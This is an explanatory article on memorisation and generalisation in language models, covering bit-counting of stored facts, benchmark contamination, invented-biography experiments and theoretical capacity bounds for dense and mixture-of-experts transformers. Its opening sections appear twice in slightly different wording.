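# Memorisation and generalisation in language models: measuring stored Wikipedia facts and detecting recalled mathematics problems

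## What is measured, and why the training data must be controlled

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its input is a passage split into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks), and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again produces sentences, answers and worked solutions. The predictions depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start as random values. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. For a sense of scale in late 2026, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models, one of which has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens in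 the first and longest stage of its training.

The usual yardstick for this kind of prediction is the loss, the model's average surprise per token over a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Validation perplexity is the same quantity on text held out of training. It is useful, but it combines factual knowledge and other abilities in a single number. Knowing where Lincoln was born lowers it, and so does following the grammar of a long sentence or getting a sum right. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, point out that two models can reach the same loss in different ways, one by memorising pieces of the data and another by reasoning better.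 Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives the example of some alternatives to the standard Transformer design that reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, but then do poorly on complex reasoning.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing function sends each token to a few of them. Most layers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model have 192 experts, and each token goes to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. The model has roughly 376 billion total parameters, but only about 24 billion active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. The inactive parameters add little computation, and experiments can determine whether they still store facts.

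### Lincoln's birthplace and Betty's wallet

People use "memorisation" for at least three abilities, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. One is word-for-word memorisation. If a model's training text includes the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y.", the model may supply the rest when given the first five words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the ending exactly. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) attributes it mostly to passages that occur many times in the training data, or to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely.

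The same model may have no answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, use this example to separate reciting a sentence from stored knowledge, meaning facts that a model can supply from its parameters alone, whatever wording it learned them in. Knowledge extraction is answering a question about a fact that the model met in training only in ordinary text, never as a question. The evidence suggests that this ability is distinct from reciting, rather than a weaker form of it that develops on the way to perfect recall. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues made invented documents half or all of the training text, their models seemed to go straight to reciting them, with no visible period of learning that carried over to other text. At a share of 5 per cent, such learning did appear, and varied documents taught the facts better than bare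 lists did.

The third ability concerns mathematics problems. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reprints a typical item from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The answer is 5. A model can produce it by working through the steps, or by recalling the answer if it saw the problem in training. Raising the price to $120 separates the two, because the correct answer becomes 15 and the memorised 5 is wrong.

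Some cases are hard to classify as either recall or a learned method. A model might have picked up the recipe "halve the price and take away three times the parents' gift", which works for any price and any gift but gives the wrong answer if the grandparents give half as much as the parents. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, define memorisation loosely, as learning that involves little generalisation, and concede that nobody has clearly distinguished the two. In practice, experimenters decide what counts as generalisation when they choose how much the new problems differ from the old ones, so a claim that a model "generalises" means little unless we know how large that difference is.

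A model should answer factual questions by recall. Nobody can work out from other facts about Lincoln that he was born in Hodgenville, so a model that names the town must have taken it from somewhere. In mathematics, recalling the answer to a whole problem instead of solving it is a fault, because there are endless possible problems and the user's is usually new. Recalling smaller results can still be part of solving a problem, as when people use remembered tables for mental arithmetic. One of the artificial tasks in Part 4.1 of Allen-Zhu's series requires the model to recall results from small tables and combine them over several steps.

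A model can answer a fact question by inference rather than recall, so a correct answer is not quite proof that it stored the fact. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training documents that say A is a student of professor B and B teaches at university X. A model that names X as A's university may have deduced it without having stored it. Models can also guess a nationality from a surname.

### Bits, questions and the generalisation gap

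Researchers can measure stored knowledge exactly when they invent the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A value chosen at random from D equally likely possibilities carries log₂ D bits. Their invented birthdays come from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits per birthday and 1.6 million bits for 100,000 people. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that gives the right date a probability of one half stores all but one of that birthday's bits. The model's predictions give a lower bound on the information it stores, and dividing that bound by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio. A model with 100 million parameters and 220 million bits of knowledge has a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also has an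 upper limit, since a parameter that occupies 8 bits of memory cannot store more than 8 bits of knowledge.

The method depends on knowing D. For real facts, nobody has a good general way to work out how many bits a fact contains. The figure for Lincoln's birthplace, for example, depends on which other towns were plausible and on how much a model could guess from Lincoln's other connections with Kentucky. Researchers mostly use closed-book question answering instead, in which they ask the model factual questions without letting it look anything up and count the correct answers.

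A percentage of correct answers is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li cite two Llama models from Meta, one ten times the size of the other, that scored 63.6 and 48.9 per cent on a test of world knowledge. There is no reason to believe that the larger model knows 1.3 times as much, even though its score is 1.3 times as high. If the test favours well-known facts, the smaller model will already have most of them, and much of what the larger one adds will not be tested. A differently worded prompt might also succeed where the first one failed, which is why Hartmann and colleagues regard any measure of this sort as an underestimate.

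For mathematics the measurement is a difference between two accuracies:

generalisation gap = accuracy on problems seen in training − accuracy on comparable unseen problems

A model that solves 80 per cent of its training problems and 60 per cent of new ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. To compare mixtures of experts with dense models, Jelassi and colleagues drew random samples from their own training data, with 5,000 problems resembling the competition problems in MATH and 1,319 resembling those in GSM8K, to match the sizes of the two official test sets. They trained their models on each problem only once.

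A model that fails every problem has a gap of zero between training and test accuracy, so the gap can't be interpreted without the two accuracies. The two sets of problems must also be comparable in difficulty. If the training problems are easier than the test problems, a gap will appear that has nothing to do with memory. This is probably less of a concern when two models are given the same two sets, because the difference in difficulty is common to both, and any remaining difference between their gaps is more likely to come from the models.

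## What is measured, and why the training data must be controlled

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads a passage as a string of tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces sentences, answers and worked solutions by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The predictions depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. As an example of scale in late 2026, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models, one of which has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens in the first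 and longest stage of its training.

The usual yardstick for this kind of prediction is the loss, the model's average surprise per token over a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Validation perplexity is the same quantity on text held out of training. It is useful, but it reflects many abilities at once. Knowing Lincoln's birthplace lowers it, and so does following the grammar of a long sentence or getting a sum right. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, point out that two models can reach the same loss in different ways, one by memorising pieces of the data and the other by reasoning better. For example, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics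 of Language Models*, a series of papers in numbered parts, reports that some alternatives to the standard Transformer often reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, yet do poorly on complex reasoning.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing function sends each token to a few of them. Most layers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model have 192 experts, and each token goes to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. The model has roughly 376 billion total parameters, but about 24 billion active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

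### Lincoln's birthplace and Betty's wallet

People use "memorisation" for at least three abilities, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. Suppose a model's training text includes a biography with the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y." If the model can supply the rest of the sentence from the first five words, that is word-for-word memorisation. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tests for it by cutting a training passage in two, giving the model the beginning, and checking whether it produces the ending exactly. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) often attributes it to passages that occur many times in the training data, or to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely.

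A model that can recite a sentence about Lincoln's birth may still have no answer when asked for the city where he was born. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses this example to separate reciting a sentence from stored knowledge, meaning facts that a model can supply from its parameters alone, whatever wording it learned them in. Knowledge extraction is answering a question about a fact that the model met only in ordinary text, never as a question. This ability seems to be distinct from reciting, rather than a stage on the way to perfect recall. Kirchenbauer and colleagues further trained existing models on text containing invented documents. When those documents made up half or all of the text, the models appeared to go straight to reciting them, with no visible period of learning that carried over to other text. When they made up 5 per cent, such learning did appear,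 and varied documents taught the facts better than bare lists did.

The third ability concerns mathematics problems. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reprints a typical item from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The answer is 5, which a model can produce by working through the steps or by recalling the answer from training. If the price is changed to $120, working through the steps correctly gives 15, while recalling the original answer still gives 5.

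Some cases, though, fall between recall and a learned method. A model might have picked up the recipe "halve the price and take away three times the parents' gift", which works for any price and any gift but fails when the grandparents give half as much as the parents. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) defines memorisation loosely, as learning that involves little generalisation, and concedes that no clear line separates the two. In practice, an experimenter draws the line by choosing how much the new problems differ from the old ones, so a claim that a model "generalises" means little unless the reader knows how much they differ.

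A model has to recall facts, because nobody can work out that Lincoln was born in Hodgenville from other facts about him. In mathematics, recalling the answer to a *whole problem* instead of solving it is a fault, because the supply of possible problems is endless and the user's problem is usually new. Solving a problem can still require some recall. Mental arithmetic relies on remembered tables, and one of Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks in Part 4.1 requires the model to recall results from small tables and combine them over several steps.

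Fact questions have the opposite complication, because a correct answer doesn't quite prove that the model stored the fact. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training documents that say A is a student of B and B is a professor at university X. A model that names X as A's university may have deduced this without having stored it.

### Bits, questions and the generalisation gap

Stored knowledge can be measured exactly when the facts are invented. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A value chosen at random from D equally likely possibilities carries log₂ D bits. Their invented birthdays are drawn from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, so there are 67,200 possibilities and each birthday carries about 16 bits. The birthdays of 100,000 people therefore carry about 1.6 million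 bits. Partial knowledge also counts. A model that gives the right date a probability of one half is one bit short of knowing it. The model's predictions give a lower bound on the information it stores, and dividing that bound by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio. A model with 100 million parameters and 220 million bits of knowledge has a ratio of 2.2 bits per parameter.

The method depends on knowing D. The number of bits in Lincoln's birthplace, for example, depends on which other towns were plausible and on how much a model could guess from the rest of Lincoln's life. For real facts, researchers mostly use closed-book question answering instead, in which they ask the model factual questions without letting it look anything up and count the correct answers.

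A percentage of correct answers is hard to interpret. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, one of Meta's Llama models scored 63.6 per cent on a test of world knowledge, and another, a tenth of its size, scored 48.9 per cent. The first score is 1.3 times the second, but that is no good reason to believe that the larger model stores 1.3 times as much knowledge. If the test favours well-known facts, the smaller model will already have many of them, and the test will miss much of what the larger model adds. A model that fails a question may also answer it correctly when it is worded differently, so Hartmann and colleagues expect such measures to be too low.

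For mathematics the measurement is a difference between two accuracies:

generalisation gap = accuracy on problems seen in training − accuracy on comparable unseen problems

A model that solves 80 per cent of its training problems and 60 per cent of new ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. To compare mixtures of experts with dense models, Jelassi and colleagues drew 5,000 problems resembling MATH, a set of harder problems, and 1,319 resembling GSM8K from their own training data, matching the sizes of the two test sets. Their models had been trained on the training problems for only one pass.

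A model that fails every problem has a gap of zero between training and test accuracy, so the gap means little without the two accuracies. The two sets of problems also need to be comparable in difficulty. If the training problems are easier than the test problems, a gap will appear that has nothing to do with memory. This matters less when comparing two models on the same two sets, because the difference in difficulty affects both models.

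### Why the open internet cannot settle the matter

Web text contains quizzes, homework sites and discussions of test questions as well as articles. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data, and it undermines both measurements. A model that names Hodgenville may have learned the fact from a biography or from a quiz that included the question and its answer. If a model solves Betty's problem, its training data may have contained the same problem with a different price.

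Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that test questions can be removed from training text by searching for them, since the search would also have to catch variants such as a question about where Lincoln grew up, a more complicated one in French, and versions in broken grammar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched data behind Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, for items that pose the same task as a test question in other words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems they checked, which come from programming contests. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs. This filter result is more reliable than the prevalence figures, which they call lower bounds, though false matches may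 have inflated them. An AI judge identified the matches, and with a hundred or more candidates per problem even a low rate of false alarms adds up, although a second check by a stronger model should have caught many of them.

Their training experiments show a more serious problem with the generalisation gap. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had never seen. It stayed flat on a related test, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. In such a case, the gap between seen and unseen puzzles would be near zero, and someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had learned to reason, when it may have learned something about MuSR.

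Hartmann and colleagues describe a comparison that could work better, which is to train a second model on the same data with one record removed and check whether it still gives the answer. On web data, this requires finding every rewording of the record, then paying for another training run. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) puts the cost of one run at roughly $100,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Smaller runs are cheaper but noisy. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters, changing the random start or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, which is as large as many of the differences one would want to detect.

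### The "physics" approach

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta's FAIR lab, and Yuanzhi Li, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, began publishing *Physics of Language Models* in 2023. (Li also co-wrote *Mixture of Parrots*.) Part 1 covers how models learn the structure of language from artificial grammars. Part 2, written with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu, covers reasoning in grade-school mathematics. Part 3 covers how models store, extract and manipulate knowledge, and how much they can hold. Part 4 compares architectures. According to the summary of the 2024 ICML tutorial *Physics of Language Models*, the aim is to find laws that hold for all language models, not just for one version of GPT or Llama.

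Allen-Zhu explains the name in Part 4.1 by analogy with frictionless planes and vacuum chambers. A physicist removes air resistance to see the effect of gravity alone. Similarly, the experimenter starts from random parameters, so the model has no prior knowledge, and generates every document the model will see. The experimenter therefore controls which facts ever appear as questions and the number of exposures, meaning how often each fact appears in training in any wording, which is very hard to count in web text. The biographies describe invented people instead of real ones like Lincoln. A model can train on all the biographies but on questions about only half of the people, then be tested on the other half. For word problems, Ye and colleagues separate the solution patterns so that none occurs in both training and testing, which rules out recalling a recipe, such as halving the price, as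 well as recalling an answer.

The experimenter changes one factor, such as the number of exposures or the amount of unrelated text mixed in, and keeps the rest fixed. The experimenter repeats the comparison across model sizes, because a pattern found at only one size could be specific to that size. Small models are enough for much of this work, since the training data can concentrate on one skill.

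Allen-Zhu tested whether such small artificial settings predict which architectures work better in large models. Part 4.2 used 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens of real web text, and found that the predictions from artificial tasks and models under 100 million parameters largely held. Allen-Zhu was evaluating his own method, although the code and results are public. The finding also concerns only the choice of design, and does not show that an amount of stored knowledge, or the size of a generalisation gap, carries over in the same way.

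Researchers can know what a model was trained on without inventing the data. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained on one published collection of 22 trillion tokens, and two pairs of them trained on identical batches, so researchers can compare sizes and designs without differences in the text confusing the results. They can also search that text for Hodgenville, but they cannot control how often it appears, or what appears alongside it, without training again.

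## Theory: how many parameters it takes to store facts

The number of bits in a model's parameters puts a ceiling on the facts it can store, whatever its design. Suppose the model has W parameters of c bits each. The parameters then have 2^(cW) possible settings, and each setting produces one fixed set of answers to a given list of questions. Now draw n facts independently at random, each with D equally likely values. Dⁿ different sets of facts could come up, and a model that can learn any of them needs at least one setting for each:

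2^(cW) ≥ Dⁿ, which means cW ≥ n × log₂ D

Storing 100,000 invented birthdays takes 1.6 million bits, so a model needs at least 100,000 16-bit parameters, roughly one per person, however long it trains.

The argument fails for a single dataset known in advance. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a programmer could write that dataset into the model's code and leave it with no trainable parameters. Such a program would give wrong answers if the birthdays were redrawn. The bound therefore concerns all the datasets that could have been drawn, for a design chosen before the draw. There is only one dataset of real facts, which is a further obstacle to counting their bits.

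### The bits in 100,000 invented people

Trained models are often only partly right, so Allen-Zhu and Li extend the count to cover imperfect answers. For N invented people, they put the stored knowledge at no less than about

N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) bits

The left-hand term covers names and the other covers attributes. N₀ is the number of possible names, 400 × 400 × 1,000 or 160 million, and p₁ is the loss on names, which is −ln of the probability that the model generates a given person's name, averaged over the N people. S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes for a person, and p₂ is the loss on attributes, which is the sum of −ln of the probability of each correct value given the name, also averaged over people. As with perplexity, e raised to a loss is the effective number of options remaining after training, so each fraction compares the number of options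 before training with the number after.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

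A model that has learned every attribute perfectly has p₂ = 0 and is credited with the full 47.6 bits per person. Its loss on names can't reach zero, because it can't predict whose biography comes next. At best, it gives each of the 100,000 names a probability of 1 in 100,000, so e^p₁ is 100,000 and each name adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or about 10.6 bits. The total is 58.2 bits per person, or about 5.8 million bits in all, which would fill at least 364,000 parameters of 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's trained models stored only about 2 bits per parameter, so in practice the figure is nearer 3 million parameters. If the same model had learned everything except the birth dates and gave every possible date equal probability, p₂ would be ln 67,200, or about 11.1, and the total would fall to 4.2 million bits.

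The count includes only the tokens of names and values, so correctly predicting stock phrases about mentorship and guidance does not increase it. The formula also leaves out the information a model stores about which 300 universities exist, but a few short lists like this are tiny compared with millions of bits.

### Fewer parameters, same number of bits

The bound limits the product cW, so a model could in principle have very few parameters if each held many bits. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √n parameters can memorise n labels, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that the inputs are not too close together. For 100 million labels that is 10,000 parameters, but each needs about 10,000 bits, so the total is still about 100 million bits. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers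 via Associative Memories*, object that a model cannot learn such constructions at ordinary precision. With 16 bits or fewer per parameter, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

A recent experiment looks at first like an exception. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave every entity its own token and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts completely. A transformer's width is the length of the vector its embedding table holds for each token. From 45 facts up to 49,920, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The model that memorised 49,920 facts had just 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table.

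Those 4,617 parameters cannot hold all the facts. Each answer was one of 16,640 entities, so the facts came to about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 parameters hold fewer than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each. The embedding table gains a row with every new entity, and by then it made up 99 per cent of the model. If the table is included, the models stored just over 2 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. They also did not test whether the growth is still logarithmic when the vocabulary has a fixed size, as it does in an ordinary language model.

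### How a network can approach the limit

Counting gives a minimum size but doesn't show that a network near that size can store the facts. Nichani and colleagues start with a single matrix. They give every subject and every answer a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. To store a fact, they multiply the answer's vector by the subject's vector to form a d × d matrix. The sum of these matrices over all the facts is called an associative memory. If Lincoln's birthplace is among the facts, multiplying this sum by Lincoln's vector returns Hodgenville's vector plus a small amount of every other answer's vector.

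Two random vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. An unrelated fact therefore adds about 1/d to a wrong answer's score (the overlap between subjects times the overlap between answers), and since the signs are random, n such facts add about √n/d. The right answer scores about 1, so retrieval works while n stays well below d², which is the number of parameters in the matrix. With d = 1,000, a million parameters can hold about a million facts, less a logarithmic factor. Perpendicular vectors would not interfere, but only 1,000 of them fit in 1,000 dimensions.

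The same idea applies to a transformer layer, which has two parts. Attention forms weighted averages of the vectors of different tokens, and an MLP, a small feedforward network, then transforms the result for each token. Nichani and colleagues study a task where the model must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and output the matching answer. They prove that one layer can answer every such question if either the attention or the MLP has about as many parameters as there are facts, again up to logarithmic factors.

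Those factors were large. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an explicit recipe for an MLP that stores F facts in about F × log F parameters, which matches the counting bound when each parameter has a fixed number of bits. In their tests inside a transformer, the best version of the recipe needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction to store the same number of facts. They also found that an MLP can store a fact that the whole transformer cannot yet use. Attention passes on a slightly inexact version of the subject, so the right answer must score clearly higher than the alternatives. Accuracy was lower when it scored only barely higher.

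All these proofs treat the vectors as fixed. If training can change them, a subject's vector can store its facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) construct a model in which each subject's vector has one block of numbers for its birthplace, another for its occupation, and so on, and the MLP only selects the block that the question asks about. For N subjects and R relations, each vector needs about R × log N dimensions. With N vectors, the total number of parameters is about the same as before.

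Training seems to produce something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, generated new random facts, and wrote them into the subjects' embeddings. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of questions about these facts, although it had not been trained on them. It had evidently learned to select answers, while the embeddings stored the facts. A capacity ratio that leaves out the embedding table can therefore be badly misleading, at least for small models like these.

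### What experts add to memory

A model can store many facts without using every parameter for every token. Jelassi and colleagues consider n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, where every token is a vector of m numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has to return the right label for every sequence. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the sequences, so by the counting argument, W must be at least n/c for a dense model. Since c grows only logarithmically in their setting, a dense model needs about n parameters, and it uses all of them for every token.

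For a mixture with K experts, they prove that the following numbers are enough, with logarithmic factors left out:

active parameters ≈ n/K + K × m
total parameters ≈ n + K × m

The proof uses attention only to average the tokens of each sequence into one vector. The router then chooses an expert using the signs of the first log₂ K numbers in that vector. These signs have K possible patterns, one for each expert, and random inputs make the patterns equally likely, so each expert receives about n/K sequences. A standard probability bound shows that, when n is large enough compared with K², an expert is very unlikely to receive more than twice that number. Each expert is a small network that has to memorise only the sequences it receives, and an existing theorem about random inputs shows that about n/K parameters are enough for this.

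Adding experts shrinks the n/K term but enlarges the router, which holds a vector of m numbers for each expert. The two terms are equal at K = √(n/m), where the number of active parameters is of the order of √(nm). For n = 10⁸ sequences and m = 10³, this gives about 316 experts (in the proof K is a power of two, so 256 or 512), and each term is about 316,000. The mixture then has about 630,000 active parameters, against 100 million for the dense model, but its total is still just over 100 million. Experts therefore reduce the computation for each token but not the storage, which is consistent with the counting argument. The √(nm) figure may be higher than necessary, because it counts m router numbers per expert and the proof uses only log₂ K of them.

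### Why experts do not help find a path

By contrast, the lower bound for graphs does not depend on the number of experts. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The model reads the edges as tokens and must determine whether a path of length two joins a fixed source to a fixed destination, meaning that the two have a neighbour in common. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its width times its number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) is at least of the order of |V| / log N, where |V| is the number of vertices and N is the length of the input.

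They adapt the proof from *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024). Imagine that Alice has a list of the source's neighbours and Bob a list of the destination's. A classical theorem says that, to find out for certain whether the lists overlap, they must in the worst case exchange about as many bits as there are vertices. A transformer that solved the path problem would give them a way to do it:

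1. Alice runs the attention step on her own edges. For each head she gets a weighted sum of vectors and the total of the weights.
2. She sends these numbers to Bob, which takes about width × heads × log N bits.
3. Bob adds the sums and weights from his own edges and divides, which gives him the exact output of the attention layer.
4. He applies the router and the chosen expert by himself and reads off the answer.

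If the model is too narrow, Alice's message is shorter than the theorem allows, so no such model can exist. The experts are used only after the message has arrived, so adding more of them makes no difference. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses the same protocol for finding the most frequent item in a list, with an MLP of any size, and *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) uses a version of it for predicting sequences.

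A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem. It gives each vertex its own coordinate and uses attention to average the edges. The model can then identify a shared neighbour because its coordinate is twice as large as that of a vertex joined to only one end. The total number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so a mixture of K experts must be √K times narrower than a dense model with the same total. On a graph of 1,000 vertices, a dense model of width 1,000 is sufficient, but a mixture of 400 experts with the same total has a width of only 50. With one head and an input of 2,000 tokens, the bound requires a width of about 90, ignoring its unknown constant.

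The lower bound also applies to dense models. Neither adding experts nor enlarging a dense model's MLP helps here, because the bottleneck is the size of the vectors that attention passes on. Jelassi and colleagues use the problem as a stand-in for reasoning because, in this setting, a model that could test connectivity or find shortest paths could also solve it. However, the problem is quite different from a grade-school word problem.

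### From the theorems to trained models

A model that satisfies the memorisation theorem returns the right label for an exact sequence it has seen. The theorem does not cover the same fact in different words, so it does not apply directly to stored knowledge. The even split among experts also depends on random inputs. Real text has many repeated phrases and common topics, so a router that used only a few signs might send far too much of it to some experts.

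Large language models also have dozens of layers, but the path theorem covers only one. The closest extension, *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), treats a related problem, deciding whether a graph of 2n vertices with one-way edges contains two vertices that point to each other. For a transformer to solve it, the product width × heads × layers × bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. This bound would allow a model with 40 layers to be 40 times narrower than a model with one, though it does not prove that such a model would succeed.

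Most of these theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training finds them. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified model does learn the right answers, in stages. When subjects far outnumber relations, the model first learns which answers fit the relation, so it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital, and only later learns to use the country.

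Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analyse a one-layer model that takes three training steps and has to pick out one informative token from a sequence. For short sequences, training succeeds with nearly the smallest possible model and the fewest possible examples. Long sequences require a larger model or more data. One of the conditions they give for success is

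examples × embedding dimension × √(MLP width) ≥ vocabulary size × (sequence length)²

up to logarithmic factors. For a given model, doubling the length of the sequences quadruples the number of examples needed to meet it. Biographies and web pages are long sequences in which few tokens matter for any one fact, so the smallest model that could store a set of facts may well be too small to learn them from ordinary text.

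Training settings also affect how many parameters a model needs. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew roughly as the number of facts to the power of 1.5. Fuller tuning of the same architecture produced the logarithmic growth in width. A model that falls short of a theoretical capacity may therefore just be badly trained. The contrast between memorising and finding paths has at least some support from training experiments, since Jelassi and colleagues saw it in models they trained on phone books and on shortest paths.

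The path theorem also assumes that the model answers without writing intermediate tokens. If it does write them, Alice and Bob can exchange a new message at every token, and the bound then applies to the product width × heads × tokens written. A narrow model could in principle make up for its small width by writing more tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues work out this advantage for chains of facts, such as the mother of a person's wife. A model that answers directly can store the answer to every possible chain in the subject's vector, or it can look up each link in an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts. They prove that answering directly requires roughly one or the other, although their bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size. With 10 relations and chains of three links, storing every chain would require room for 1,000 answers in each subject's vector. A one-layer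 model that writes down each intermediate name needs room for only 10, because once it has written the wife's name, it can look up her vector and find her mother's name there.

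## Invented biographies: when a stored fact can be used to answer a question

Counting parameters shows whether a set of facts can fit into a model, but not whether a model that learned them from ordinary text can answer a question about them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2023 in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Other researchers have since repeated and extended the experiment, and in one case seemed to contradict its results.

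### The biographies and the questions

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and work city. In the bioS dataset, a program writes one sentence for each attribute, choosing from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography begins with her birth on October 2, 1996, followed by her early years in Princeton, her studies at MIT, and her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in this order, and the person's name appears only in the first sentence.

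Text written from templates is stiff, so Allen-Zhu and Li also had a Llama model with 30 billion parameters write about the same people more freely. In this dataset, bioR, Anya is a social media strategist who loves travelling. Whenever a biography left out one of the six attributes, they had the model write it again.

Each person has six questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and an answer counts only if it matches exactly. The training data includes the questions about only half of the people (the quizzed half), and the models are tested on questions about the unquizzed half. The main models are small, with 124 million parameters for bioS and 302 million for bioR.

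### Questions early or questions late

When biographies and questions were mixed from the start of training, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the half of people who had no questions in the training data on bioS, and 77.7 per cent on bioR.

Developers usually train in a different order, with a long stage on ordinary text followed by fine-tuning, a shorter stage on examples of the behaviour they want. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by keeping all the questions for fine-tuning, and accuracy on the unquizzed half fell sharply. The bioS model averaged only 9.7 per cent on that half, although it had gone through the biographies 540 times, predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and learned the quizzed half's answers almost perfectly during fine-tuning. Birth dates, which it got right 33 per cent of the time, accounted for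 more than half of that average. Answering "New York, NY" to every work-city question would be right 13.7 per cent of the time and add about 2 points to the average, so the other four attributes contributed very little.

The model's size does not explain the failure, because a model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, failed in the same way after 1,350 passes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, did only slightly better, so the failure was not simply a result of fine-tuning overwriting the biographies.

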